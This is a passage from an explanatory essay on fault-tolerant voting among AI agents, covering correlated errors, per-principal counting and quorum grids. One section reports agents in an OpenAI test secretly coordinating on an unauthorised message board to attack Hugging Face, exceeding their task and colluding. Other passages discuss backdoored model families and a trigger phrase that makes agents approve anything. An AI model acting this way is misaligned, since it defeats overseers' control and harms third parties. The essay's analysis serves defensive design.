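*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* credits the result to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). With 100 instances and r = 0.2, the formula gives 100/20.8, or about 4.8 votes. As the number of instances grows, the number of votes approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

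| Average correlation r | 10 instances | 100 instances | 1,000 instances | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At r = 0.2, the step from 100 instances to 1,000 adds less than a fifth of a vote.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) measured a quantity related to r in real models. The study turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 yes-or-no queries and put them to 12 models from several developers. In its statistical model, each language model has a hidden score on each question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the language models and reflects the question's difficulty, and the rest is specific to each one. The hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.55, with about 0.7 to 0.8 between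 models from the same developer and about 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different developers.

These figures can't go straight into the formula, because r is the correlation between errors, which is lower. For models that are each right about 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.55 between hidden scores corresponds to an error correlation of about one third. Twelve such models count as about two and a half independent votes.

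Turkmen and colleagues also show that the error of even the best possible voting rule has a floor. Imagine infinitely many models, each with accuracy α, whose hidden scores all have the same correlation ρ. Their individual luck averages out, so the majority is wrong exactly when the common part of the score is bad enough. The probability of that is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal bell curve. At 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.55, the floor is about 13%. Going from one model to infinitely many cuts the error only from 20% to 13%, and at ρ = 0.75, roughly the figure for models from a single developer, it stops near 17%.

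Real groups of models gained even less. The five most accurate models together were wrong on 17.0% of the medical queries, about the same as the best single model in one of the runs. Choosing five models partly for how their errors overlapped lowered the rate to 16.3%. This method picked models from several developers, so variety does help, but by less than one percentage point in this test.

### Why an average is no protection against an attacker

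The effective number of votes can't replace n in the fault bound n > 3f. It describes how much the group's vote varies over ordinary questions, while f is the maximum number of members that can be bad in the worst case. If 100 copies are worth 4.8 votes, the fact that 4.8 > 3 × 1 doesn't show that the group can tolerate one bad member, because a group with many effective votes can still fail completely on one input.

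Suppose 100 copies each err independently on 1% of ordinary inputs. Suppose also that one input in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes all of them approve any request. The average correlation is about 0.01, and the formula gives about 51 effective votes, which seems to be enough for a reliable group. But an attacker who learns the phrase will include it every time, so all 100 copies will fail on every attempt, even though the estimated correlation was accurate for the inputs it came from.

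He and Yu prove a general version of this. If one event makes every copy in a model family endorse the same invalid decision, and there are enough copies to form a quorum by themselves, the probability of a bad decision is at least the probability of that event. Adding copies can't lower this minimum, which in the example is one in 10,000 as long as nobody is choosing the inputs.

According to He and Yu, an attacker can invalidate an honest correlation estimate, for example by picking tasks after the estimate is complete, exploiting a provider's update, or corrupting a source that many members use. Test questions are a poor guide to these attacks because nobody wrote them to defeat a particular group of models. A bound that relies on a correlation estimate would have to use the worst case over everything the attacker can do, which is much harder to measure than an average.

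Mixing models makes such an attack harder but may not prevent it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compare shared mistakes between language models to an older finding that an input designed to fool one machine-learning system often fools another. This comparison does not show how often an attack on one language model works on another, and neither do correlations measured on exams. For example, a correlation of 0.4 between two models on medical questions does not mean that an attack on one has a 40% chance of working on the other.

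### Shared inputs and shared infrastructure

In all the studies above, the models being compared received the same questions. A badly worded question may mislead every model that reads it, so some of the measured agreement comes from the shared input rather than the models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried to separate these two sources of agreement by generating 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asking models to respond to each with A, B, C or D. The strings have no right answer and contain no misleading facts.

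The models still agreed more than chance would explain. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected from how often each model picks each letter. A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond that, and 1 means perfect agreement. Some pairs of models reached 0.35. The pattern was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1. The researchers attribute the agreement to similar biases in the models' weights. The experiment doesn't show how much such biases matter when a question does have an answer, but it rules out shared factual knowledge as the only source of correlation.

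Researchers have argued that common input alone can make agents fail together more than they have measured it. He and Yu argue that shared evidence can outweigh any variety among the models. Suppose ten agents, built on five different models, vote on whether to delete a database, and all consult the same week-old record of which databases are in use. Every agent may reason perfectly and still vote to delete a database that somebody started using yesterday. An ambiguous policy or a faulty tool that all the agents use can have the same effect.

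Members of a voting group can't avoid sharing some input, because they have to vote on the same proposal. He and Yu's protocol also requires each member to receive the same package of evidence. This prevents confusion about what the group has approved, but it gives an attacker a single package to corrupt. Members could collect evidence separately, though they would then disagree more often for harmless reasons.

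Common infrastructure includes the company that serves the model. A provider can update the weights without telling its customers, and the update reaches every instance that uses the service, whoever owns it. He and Yu would treat a silent update as a reason to distrust earlier estimates. They recommend that operators keep running a fixed set of test cases to detect changes in behaviour, and that the group stop approving decisions until somebody has measured its errors again.

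### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on security problems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but ended up attacking Hugging Face together. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

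Of roughly 1,200 instances, about 700 took part in the attack. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that the instances exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Newsbeast's Greek article *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* gives the exact number of participants as 688. It also cites OpenAI's explanation that the board began when one agent left a message asking for help and others found it.

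The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports OpenAI's statement that its agents broke in on their own. According to Newsbeast, an agent called PHASEONE began coordinating other agents and giving them instructions, though nobody had programmed it to. Many agents acknowledged in their messages that the attack fell outside the scope of their test, but with very few exceptions they joined in.

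Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents that put the group ahead of their own assignments. One wrote in its reasoning that it should obey the collective. It tried to delay, but was apparently persuaded to run an experiment that meant failing its own task. The agents gave something up for one another, so this is better evidence than Palisade's shutdown experiments that copies might act as a single party. It is weaker evidence about their goals, because an agent that has read hundreds of messages urging cooperation may just be following the latest instructions in its context.

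All three causes of joint failure seem to have contributed. METR found that the testers had mistakenly given the agents that communicated a task that could not be done as set, and this common input pushed them to look for ways around the rules. The agents then created a second common input by writing on the message board. Common weights probably mattered too, but the participants were not all copies of one model. Newsbeast writes of two OpenAI models, and Mother Jones names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of those that cooperated. Anyone counting models would have recorded two separate failures, although the agents had worked together.

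The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, because they didn't have time to read them by hand. They didn't notice the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it. Sol could also have made innocent errors. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks an answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake. An AI that reviews the conduct of its own copies may have similar blind spots. The broad picture doesn't depend on Sol's reading alone, since OpenAI acknowledged the break-in, but the finer claims about what agents intended deserve some caution.

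### Should the 1,200 count as one unit?

Suppose the 1,200 instances had been members of a voting group with one vote each. The group could have tolerated at most 399 bad members, but about 700 went bad. Tolerating 700 would have required at least 901 more members, all good. If each instance had independently had a 1% chance of going wrong, only about a dozen would have, so a designer who assumed independence would have considered 700 failures impossible.

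If the group had counted OpenAI as one unit with one vote, the whole incident would have counted as one faulty member, and three other non-faulty principals would have been enough to meet n > 3f. This holds even though OpenAI never ordered the attack. The safe assumption is that all 1,200 instances could go bad, not only the 700 that did, since nobody could have known beforehand which would join. Some of the other 500 may have declined to take part, but others may never have come across the board, so their absence doesn't prove restraint.

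The drawback is that the group ignores 500 instances that may have been working properly, but it loses little if they had little to add. At r = 0.2, even 500 well-behaved copies are worth no more than five independent votes, and the number could well be lower for copies of one or two models with one employer.

One incident cannot establish how often this happens. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents, across several major developers, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but that count includes agents that acted alone as well as any that acted together. METR wants future investigations to examine whether instances colluded. The conditions at OpenAI were also unusual, because many capable agents were stuck on a task they could not complete legitimately.

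The incident supports treating one owner's instances as a single unit, but it gives less support to assuming that different owners' instances will fail separately. The 1,200 agents shared an owner, a test environment, a faulty task and a message board, and it's unclear which of these did the most to bring them together. If agents from ten companies had found the same board, some of them might have joined too. When agents from different companies debate a proposal before voting, they read one another's messages, which gives them a channel much like the one OpenAI's agents had to find for themselves.

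## How does a fault bound work when each principal counts once?

If one event can make all of a principal's instances faulty, designers have to specify which members may fail together as well as how many may fail. The bound n > 3f limits only the number of failures.

### Fail-prone sets and the Q3 condition

*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) introduced the list of fail-prone sets, which can replace the number f. The designers assume that all the members that fail belong to one set on the list. Listing every set of f members is equivalent to the ordinary assumption, but the list can also reflect what the designers know about the members. Malkhi and Reiter mention servers in the same administrative domain, which an attacker may capture together, and servers with identical hardware and software. Hirt and Maurer independently developed the same idea and called it adversary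 structures.

The quorums then have to meet the same two requirements as under n > 3f, now stated for sets:

- Whichever fail-prone set turns bad, any two quorums still share a good member.
- Whichever fail-prone set falls silent, some quorum contains none of its members.

Quorums that meet both requirements exist exactly when no three fail-prone sets together cover all the members. Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, call this the Q3 condition.

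To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that three fail-prone sets, F₁, F₂ and F₃, cover every principal. Some quorum must avoid F₁, and some quorum must avoid F₂. Any member these quorums share is outside both F₁ and F₂, so it must be in F₃. But all of F₃ may be bad, and then every shared member can vote both ways.

The condition is also sufficient. If no three fail-prone sets cover the group, the designers can form a quorum for each fail-prone set from everyone outside it. The quorums for F₁ and F₂ share everyone outside both sets. No third fail-prone set can contain all of those shared members, so at least one of them is good.

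### More than 3f principals

Suppose the group has m principals, each with at least one instance, and each fail-prone set consists of all the instances of some f principals. From here on, f is the number of bad principals.

Three fail-prone sets contain the instances of at most 3f principals. If m > 3f, at least one principal is left over, its instances lie outside all three sets, and the Q3 condition holds. If m ≤ 3f, the principals can be divided into three lots of at most f each. Every lot fits inside a fail-prone set, so three fail-prone sets cover the whole group and the condition fails. Therefore

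Q3 holds exactly when m > 3f

The fault bound depends only on the number of principals, m, however many instances each one runs. Suppose nine principals run one instance each and a tenth runs 30,000, so m = 10. The group can tolerate any three bad principals, and any seven principals form a quorum. Seven can act when the other three are silent. Any two quorums share at least four principals, and since at most three are bad, at least one shared principal is good. If the group counted instances, the tenth principal could defeat it by running five, but when the group counts principals, the tenth has one vote in ten however many instances it runs.

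Malkhi and Reiter analyzed a closely related case, in which servers sit in local clusters on a wide-area network and at most one cluster is faulty at a time. They treat each cluster as a single "super-element", represented by one or more of its servers. With m clusters, where m is greater than three, a quorum is (m + 2)/2 clusters, rounded up. More generally, if up to f of m principals can be faulty, the smallest quorum is (m + f + 1)/2 principals, rounded up.

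They also found a stricter condition for groups that store unsigned data. A reader who cannot check a signature can only count how many members report the same value, so any two quorums must share enough good members for the reader to rule out that all of them are bad. This is possible only if no *four* fail-prone sets cover the group. By the same derivation, there must be more than 4f principals. A group of agents that leaves unsigned notes in a common memory would therefore need five principals, rather than four, to tolerate a single bad principal.

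The derivation assumes that members can tell instances apart and know which principal controls each. If a principal enters under a second name and nobody notices, it has two votes, and f has to allow for both. The derivation also assumes that separate principals fail independently, which may be false if they rent the same model.

### When instances share their principal's name

Some principals will not give each instance its own identifier, because it's simpler to have them all sign with one company key and because a company may not want outsiders to know which of its agents did what. Members that share an identifier are called homonyms. In *Byzantine agreement with homonyms*, Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues (2013) worked out how many different identifiers a group needs to reach agreement, assuming that bad members can lie about everything except their identifier. In one of their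 example protocols, users appear only under their domain names, so others know which domain a message came from but not which user sent it.

In their notation, n processes (here, instances) share ℓ identifiers, and up to t of the instances are bad. The bad instances may be spread over several identifiers or concentrated under one. The fault bound depends on the network. In a synchronous network, instances proceed in rounds, and every message arrives in the round it was sent. In a partially synchronous network, a finite number of messages may be lost, and nobody knows when the losses will stop.

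A synchronous group needs more than 3t identifiers to tolerate t bad instances (ℓ > 3t). To prove that three identifiers are too few for one bad instance, suppose some algorithm works for identifiers A, B and C. Imagine two sets of honest instances, one starting with the value 0 and the other with 1, connected in a ring in the order A0, B0, C0, A1, B1, C1, and back to A0. Each instance has one neighbour with each of the other two identifiers, as in a real group.

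Now look at neighbouring pairs:

- B1 hears A1, while C1 hears A0. To them this looks like a real group in which A is one bad instance that behaves differently towards B and C. Both started with 1, so the algorithm must make them decide 1.
- A0 and B0 likewise hear two different versions of C. Both started with 0, so they must decide 0.
- C1 and A0 hear two different versions of B. To them B looks bad, so they must decide the same value as each other. But C1 decides 1 and A0 decides 0.

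This contradiction means that no such algorithm exists. The same is true if A0 stands for twenty honest instances, because one bad instance can send as many messages under A's name in a round as all twenty. Adding honest instances under an existing name therefore doesn't help.

If ℓ > 3t, a synchronous group can reuse any algorithm written for ℓ members with separate identifiers. All the instances under one name jointly simulate one member, and each round of the original algorithm takes two rounds. In the first, the instances under a name send one another their current states and all pick one by the same fixed rule, such as the smallest. In the second, they send the messages that the original algorithm prescribes for that state and compute the next one. A bad instance can corrupt the simulation for its own name, which makes that simulated member faulty. At the end, all instances announce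 the result, and each adopts the value that came from more than 2t names, so a good instance reaches the right decision even if it shares a name with a bad one.

The theorem's t is the number of bad instances, but the simulation depends only on the number of spoiled names. Suppose A runs 500 instances that all turn hostile, while B, C and D run one honest instance each. Of the 503 instances, 500 are bad, and the usual bound requires fewer than a third to be. The simulation still works because only one name in four is spoiled. In a synchronous network where every principal has one identifier, agreement is possible whenever there are more than 3f principals, where f is the number whose names are spoiled. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues don't state the result in this form, but their proof carries over unchanged.

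### Why honest copies can do harm

Lost messages break the selecting round. Two honest instances under one name may then settle on different states and contradict each other, and the rest of the group can't distinguish this from a single traitor telling two stories. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues prove that a partially synchronous group can agree only if

ℓ > (n + 3t)/2 and n > 3t

The number of identifiers required now depends on the size of the group, so adding an honest instance can make agreement impossible. We can see why by writing the first condition as 2ℓ − n > 3t. At most n − ℓ names can have more than one instance, so at least 2ℓ − n names have exactly one. The condition therefore guarantees at least 3t + 1 names with a single instance each.

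With four names and one bad instance, agreement is possible for four instances but not for five. Suppose D is bad and C runs two honest instances. A and one of C's instances start with 0, B and C's other instance start with 1, and the network delays all messages between these two pairs. The pair with A hears from A, C and D, and can't wait for B because B might be bad and staying silent. D sends this pair exactly what honest instances starting with 0 would send, so the pair decides 0. The pair with B hears from B, C and D, and D acts towards it as if everyone had started with 1, so it decides 1. Each pair heard from three of the four names, but the two names they shared were D, which lied, and C, whose two honest instances started with different values. If C had only one instance, it could not have taken both sides.

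Seven identifiers are enough for a group of ten instances to withstand one bad instance, but not for a group of eleven. The table gives the smallest number of identifiers that lets a group withstand one bad instance. Its last row covers the special case where a bad instance can send each recipient only one message per round.

| Conditions | 10 instances | 100 instances | 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
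| Synchronous | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Partially synchronous | 7 | 52 | 502 |
| Either network, one message per recipient per round, receivers count copies | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the special case, ℓ > t is enough if n > 3t. Receivers can again count messages instead of names, because each bad instance adds only one to the count. At least one name must still have no bad instances behind it, because the names take turns leading the protocol and the protocol needs such a leader to finish. If receivers can't count identical messages, the limit on sending doesn't help.

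Delporte-Gallet and colleagues suggest that this limit suits machines that malfunction rather than attackers who can generate extra traffic. It doesn't solve the problem of copying, because n > 3t counts instances again and a principal can add as many bad ones as it likes. In the doctoral thesis *Problème du Consensus dans le Modèle Homonyme* (2013), Tran-The, a co-author of the homonym paper, reduces the number of identifiers another way, by letting every member know how many instances share each name.

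A group on the Internet should probably assume partial synchrony at best, and under that assumption sharing one company key among instances weakens the fault bound. If every instance has its own identifier and the others know its principal, a group of four principals can tolerate one bad principal, however many instances it runs. If instances can only be identified by their principal's name, adding a single honest instance beyond one per principal removes that guarantee.

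### Three rules for a principal's vote

Separate identifiers let the others see that C's two instances disagree, but the group still needs a rule for deciding C's vote. If the group counts a principal as soon as any of its instances votes, the failure above recurs. Suppose A, D and one of C's instances approve a payment while B, D and C's other instance refuse it. Each side then has three of the four principals, so the group makes two contradictory decisions even though only D is dishonest.

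Under a *spokesman* rule, the group counts only the vote of one named instance per principal. This is Malkhi and Reiter's construction with one server standing for each cluster, so m > 3f applies directly. But if the spokesman is corrupted by a hostile web page, so is the principal's vote, even if its other 99 instances are fine. If the spokesman crashes, its replacement has to know how it voted, or an honest principal may contradict itself. A company that plans for this can easily keep a record of the votes, but one that treats its agents as disposable may forget to.

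Under a *split-weight* rule, every principal has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its instances. With ten principals, a decision needs a weight of 7. Only bad instances vote for both of two contradictory decisions, so the combined weight behind the two is at most 10 plus the weight of the bad instances. Together the two decisions need 14, so bad instances with a total weight of 3 or less can't produce both.

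Splitting a principal's weight among its instances handles partial failures better than using a spokesman does. If one instance in a hundred is faulty at each of the ten principals, the faulty weight is only 0.1 out of 10. A rule that counts a principal as faulty whenever any of its instances is faulty would count all ten as faulty.

Split weight also has drawbacks. The group has to fix the list of instances before each vote. Otherwise a principal could vote with one instance at full weight, then start nine more and vote again with those, for a total of 1.9. Instances that have finished their work but remain on the list hold weight that goes unused. And if three principals are silent, the other seven reach a weight of 7 only if all their instances vote the same way.

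Under a *capped-weight* rule, each instance counts as one vote up to some maximum per principal. The cap gives larger principals more say, and the group pays for this in fault tolerance. Take the nine principals with one instance each and a tenth with many:

| Cap per principal | Total votes | Bad principals tolerated, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 13 | 1 |
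| 5 | 14 | 0 |

Even with a cap of two, the group can tolerate one fewer bad principal, because in the worst case a bad principal holds the double vote. If all ten principals ran enough instances to reach the cap, the group could again tolerate three. The loss comes from principals having unequal votes, and allowing unequal votes is the reason for a cap above one.

Split weight looks like the best choice for principals whose instances are long-lived and do similar work, because it uses the instances that are still good. For principals that start and stop subagents all day, keeping the list current would be a nuisance, so a spokesman with a reliable record of its votes is simpler.

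### Can a principal's own instances agree?

A principal might want its instances to discuss a proposal and then settle on one vote. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested how well language-model agents reach agreement. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In each round it sent the others a proposed number and a short justification, read their proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another.

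Only 41.6% of 600 runs with no bad agents succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen, at 46.6% against 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts rather than agreement on an invalid number. Telling the agents that some of the others might be malicious reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although every agent was honest. When the researchers added between one and four bad agents to eight honest ones, success fell further, again mostly because groups timed out.

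The study tested only two small models from one family, with one adversarial strategy and 25 runs per setting, and the frontier models of late 2026 may do much better. Copies of a model can be bad at coordinating even though there is evidence that they tend to give the same wrong answers. An exam question pulls every copy towards the same answer, but in this game each agent started with a different number and nothing favoured any one number.

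A principal has little need to know how well its agents reach agreement, because ordinary software can do it for them. With no bad agents, a program that made everyone adopt the smallest proposed number would have won Berdoz and colleagues' game in one round. The group simulation for homonyms uses the same kind of rule. A principal can let its instances argue about the merits of a proposal, then have a conventional program collect their votes and cast one on the principal's behalf. That program then acts as a spokesman, so it needs the same protection.

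### The complaint of the large principal

A company that runs 500 useful agents may object to having the same vote as a company that runs one. One reason is that it thinks 500 opinions should count for more. Copies of one model add little to the group's judgement, because their errors are correlated and 500 of them can be worth only a few independent votes. The large company can also combine its agents' findings into a single well-argued submission, which the other principals can read before they vote.

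The complaint is stronger when it concerns unequal stakes. Suppose ten companies vote on how to route a shared stream of orders, and one of them supplies 80% of the orders. Under equal votes, seven small companies can impose a decision whose cost falls mainly on the large one. The group could give the large company a veto over its own orders, which would let it block some decisions without helping it pass any. Or the group could weight votes by something harder to multiply than instances, as open blockchains do with computing work or with money that members put at risk.

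With unequal weights, the Q3 condition requires the f heaviest principals to hold less than a third of the total between them. A principal with 30% of the weight uses up nearly all of that alone, so the group could survive its failure, but not if another principal holding 4% failed too. Even if a large principal is honest, the others have to plan for an intruder taking over its account. Equal votes protect them against that better than any other weighting, which seems a good reason to make equal votes the default and handle unusual stakes through vetoes.

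With equal votes, a large principal gains by posing as several small ones. A cap on votes reduces this incentive, but only weighting votes by stake removes it, because splitting a stake between two names doesn't change its total weight.

### Stellar's count of organisations

Stellar, a blockchain for payments, already counts organisations instead of machines. Servers called validators vote on each new block of transactions, and each validator has a quorum set, a list of the other validators whose agreement it requires. In configuration instructions last updated in July 2020, the non-profit Stellar Development Foundation tells operators to choose validators run by organisations they trust. The software, Stellar Core, then groups validators by home domain, which is the organisation's web domain. It requires a simple majority within each group and applies the Byzantine threshold (3f + 1) between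 organisations.

A validator declares its home domain on the ledger, and the organisation that runs it publishes a file on that domain with information about its validators. Anyone can then look up a validator's key and check who runs it.

According to Rice's *Decentralization, double time*, the foundation's own validators in 2025 listed seven organisations, each running three validators. Any two of an organisation's three validators could cast its vote, and the foundation's validators accepted a block once five of the seven organisations agreed. This matches the bound on principals with two faulty organisations, since 7 > 3 × 2 and the smallest quorum is (7 + 2 + 1)/2 = 5. An organisation that added a hundred validators would still have one vote in seven.

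Whether the network keeps running depends more on which validators fail than on how many. It could lose eleven of its 21 validators and continue, if those were all the validators of two organisations and one from each of the other five. But losing six would halt it if three organisations each lost two.

A variant of the spokesman rule gives an organisation three validators and requires two of them to agree, which lets it vote even if one crashes. Any two majorities of the three share at least one validator, so the organisation can't contradict itself as long as that validator is honest. If an intruder controls one validator and the other two disagree, the organisation can appear to vote both ways. An organisation worried about this could run four validators and require three of them to agree.

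Stellar adopted this design after earlier problems with its network. Rice recalls that in the early years, the foundation was the only organisation common to all quorum sets, so the network would have halted if the foundation had gone offline. In 2019 the foundation persuaded operators to list four other organisations as well. On 15 May of that year, several of them took their validators down for maintenance at the same time, and the network stopped for 67 minutes. The leading organisations, which Stellar calls Tier 1, now have to run three validators each.

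The Stellar Development Foundation planned to have 13 organisations in Tier 1 by the end of 2025, enough to tolerate four failures, but growth has been slower. In 2026, it announced three new members in *MoneyGram, Figure Markets, and Range to Help Secure the Stellar Network* and expected them to be fully integrated by mid-August. If they have joined the earlier seven, the network can tolerate three failed organisations.

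Adding an organisation takes human judgement, because each existing operator decides for itself whether a candidate is legitimate and competent enough to trust. The Stellar Development Foundation's *The company you keep* says that nobody at the foundation can appoint a Tier 1 validator. Rice says that the network resists Sybil attacks because it doesn't allow anonymous participation. Douceur argued that open systems need someone to vouch for identities, and here the members do that instead of a central authority. This has worked for about seven well-known organisations, but a group that admitted thousands of small firms and their agents would need a method that takes less work.

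Stellar lets each operator choose its own quorum set, whereas the derivation above gives the whole group one list of fail-prone sets. Cachin and Tackmann point out that Stellar's quorums are not standard Byzantine quorums, even when all members make the same choices. So Stellar's numbers match m > 3f, but the theorem doesn't automatically apply to it. They propose a different system that gives each member its own fail-prone sets and includes the ordinary theory as a special case.

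Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry all the way down* that wherever agreement is possible with individual lists, the group can construct a single common list that also allows it. Individual lists do tolerate more patterns of failure, but in the additional patterns members can complete only tasks simpler than agreement. Individual lists may still be convenient for AI agents, since nobody has to get every member to accept one list. A company may also have private reasons to suspect that two of the others are colluding, which it can reflect in its own list.

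Every organisation that follows the foundation's instructions runs Stellar Core. Counting organisations protects the network against a dishonest or careless operator, but not against a bug in the program they all use.

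## Can one bound cover shared models as well as shared owners?

If all the principals in a voting group rent the same model, a single flaw could affect them all, as it could the organisations that all run Stellar Core. Fail-prone sets can represent both this risk and the risk from shared ownership. But accounting for each shared cause of failure makes the sets larger, which makes it harder to meet the Q3 condition that no three of them cover the whole group.

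### Sixteen servers in a grid

Christian Cachin published an example with two shared causes of failure in 2001. Keller (2020) retells it in *Generalized Quorums for Consensus* and extends it to larger groups. Sixteen servers form a grid, with a row for each of four locations and a column for each of four operating systems. An attacker who finds a flaw in Windows NT can take over a whole column, and one who breaks into the Tokyo site can take over a whole row.

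Cachin's design tolerates losing one site and one operating system at once. For example, losing Tokyo and Windows NT removes 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 servers, because one server in Tokyo runs Windows NT. A plain threshold, which requires 16 > 3f, tolerates the loss of only five.

Each fail-prone set is one row plus one column of the four-by-four grid, so three of them cover at most three rows and three columns. This leaves at least one server outside all three sets, where an uncovered row meets an uncovered column, so the Q3 condition holds. Each quorum is the nine servers left after removing one row and one column. Any two quorums share at least a two-by-two square of servers. A fail-prone set can cover at most three of those four, so the two quorums share at least one good server.

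The grid is weaker than the plain threshold against some failures. It survives seven bad servers only if they fit into one row and one column. Three silent servers can halt the group if no two of them share a location or an operating system. Leaving out one row and one column removes at most two of them, so every quorum contains at least one. If the four servers that two quorums share are all bad, the group can make two contradictory decisions. The plain threshold survives any five bad servers.

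The designers can partly fix this weakness by also listing every set of three servers as fail-prone. Any two row-and-column sets leave at least four servers uncovered, and a set of three can't cover four, so Q3 still holds. It would not hold if they listed every set of four. With sixteen servers, the designers can prepare for any five failures, or they can prepare for any three and for the loss of one location with one operating system. Which is better depends on how sure they are that they know why servers fail together.

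Keller works out the rule for larger grids. A group can prepare to lose (r − 1)/3 of its r rows, rounded down, and the same fraction of its columns.

| Locations × operating systems | Servers | Bad servers under n > 3f | Rows and columns lost in the grid | Servers lost in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 5 | 1 and 1 | 7 |
| 7 × 4 | 28 | 9 | 2 and 1 | 13 |
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 16 | 2 and 2 | 24 |
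| 10 × 10 | 100 | 33 | 3 and 3 | 51 |

Keller's table correctly gives 24 failures for the seven-by-seven grid, but her text gives 28. The higher figure comes from adding two rows and two columns of seven servers each, which double-counts the four servers where they cross.

In the largest grid, more than half of the 100 servers can fail, and 49 form a quorum. Any two quorums overlap even though each holds less than half of the servers, because each consists of the servers where seven rows cross seven columns. Two quorums have at least four rows and four columns in common, so they share at least sixteen servers.

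### Owners as rows, models as columns

Cachin and Keller wrote about servers. The adaptation to AI agents below is new and rests only on the Q3 condition and the arithmetic shown.

Arrange the instances in a grid with a row for each of *p* principals and a column for each of *k* model families, so that every principal runs one instance from each family. The group wants to tolerate *a* bad principals and *b* bad families at the same time, so a fail-prone set contains every instance run by some *a* principals and every instance from some *b* families.

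Three such sets cover at most 3a rows and 3b columns. If p > 3a and k > 3b, at least one row and one column remain, and the instance where they meet is outside all three sets. If p ≤ 3a, three sets can cover every row, and if k ≤ 3b, they can cover every column. Therefore

Q3 holds exactly when p > 3a and k > 3b

Extra principals can't make up for too few model families. With three families and b = 1, the condition fails even with a million principals, because three fail-prone sets, each containing one family, can together cover every instance. No Byzantine quorum system can then survive the loss of a family. For the same reason, Senn and Cachin (2025), in *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes*, limit their grids to attributes with at least four values. They compare this to the rule that a group needs four members to tolerate one bad member.

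The smallest useful grid has sixteen instances, one for each pairing of four principals with four model families. It tolerates one dishonest principal together with a backdoor in one family. Keller also adds a third attribute, cloud provider, to the servers' operating system and location. With four values for each attribute, there are 64 servers. The group can lose one provider, one operating system and one location at once, which is 37 servers, while a plain threshold allows 21. A similar extension would suit agents that share a hosting company.

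The full grid requires each company to run four models honestly, including some it would not otherwise have chosen. Suppose the companies are A, B, C and D, the families are W, X, Y and Z, and A saves money by running X under all four labels. A has no hostile intentions, but a backdoor in X corrupts every instance of X, including all four of A's. If D is dishonest too, the bad instances are all of A's and D's plus the X instances at B and C, ten of the sixteen. The quorum that leaves out B and Y and the quorum that leaves out C and Z share only the instances that A and D label W and X. All four are bad, so the group can make two contradictory decisions.

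Some companies may worry more about dishonest owners and others more about faulty models. Senn and Cachin let each member choose the attribute it thinks best predicts failure, and they prove that any mixture of choices is compatible. In a group of 28 processes on four operating systems in seven locations, a member that worries about operating systems can prepare to lose all seven processes on one system and one on each of the other three, or ten in all. A member that worries about locations can prepare to lose two whole locations, or eight processes. Under the plain threshold, both would prepare for the loss of any nine processes.

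With agents, a company that fears its partners could thus vote alongside one that fears backdoors, and the two would not have to settle their disagreement first. But a member that chooses the wrong attribute may lose its guarantees, and each choice covers one attribute plus only a few other failures. Those few can sometimes all come from a second shared cause. In the group of 28, the three extra processes that fail may all be in one location, so the member that worries about operating systems can tolerate losing one system and one whole location together. In a grid of four principals and four model families, no choice allows any extra failures, so none covers losing a whole principal and a whole family together.

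### One model per principal

A company that has settled on one model has little reason to pay for three others, so full grids will probably be rare. More realistically, each principal runs all its instances on one model and casts one vote. Senn and Cachin's results don't cover this case because they require exactly one process for every combination of attributes, but the Q3 condition still applies.

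A fail-prone set now contains all the principals that use one family, plus any a others. Three such sets can cover the three largest families and up to 3a of the remaining principals. Therefore

Q3 holds exactly when the principals outside the three largest families number more than 3a

With 16 principals in four families of four, four principals are outside the three largest families. Since 4 > 3, the group can lose one whole family and one more principal. With 12 principals in four families of three, only three are outside, so the condition fails. Adding up to three principals to the 12 would not help, because the smallest of the four families would still have at most three members. With more families, fewer principals are enough. Ten are enough if they form five families of two, and seven are enough if each uses a different family.

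When all families are the same size, this condition allows exactly the same failures as the plain threshold. For example, sixteen principals can tolerate any five bad ones under n > 3f, which already covers a family of four plus one other principal. Listing the families helps only when their sizes differ, which seems likely in a real market.

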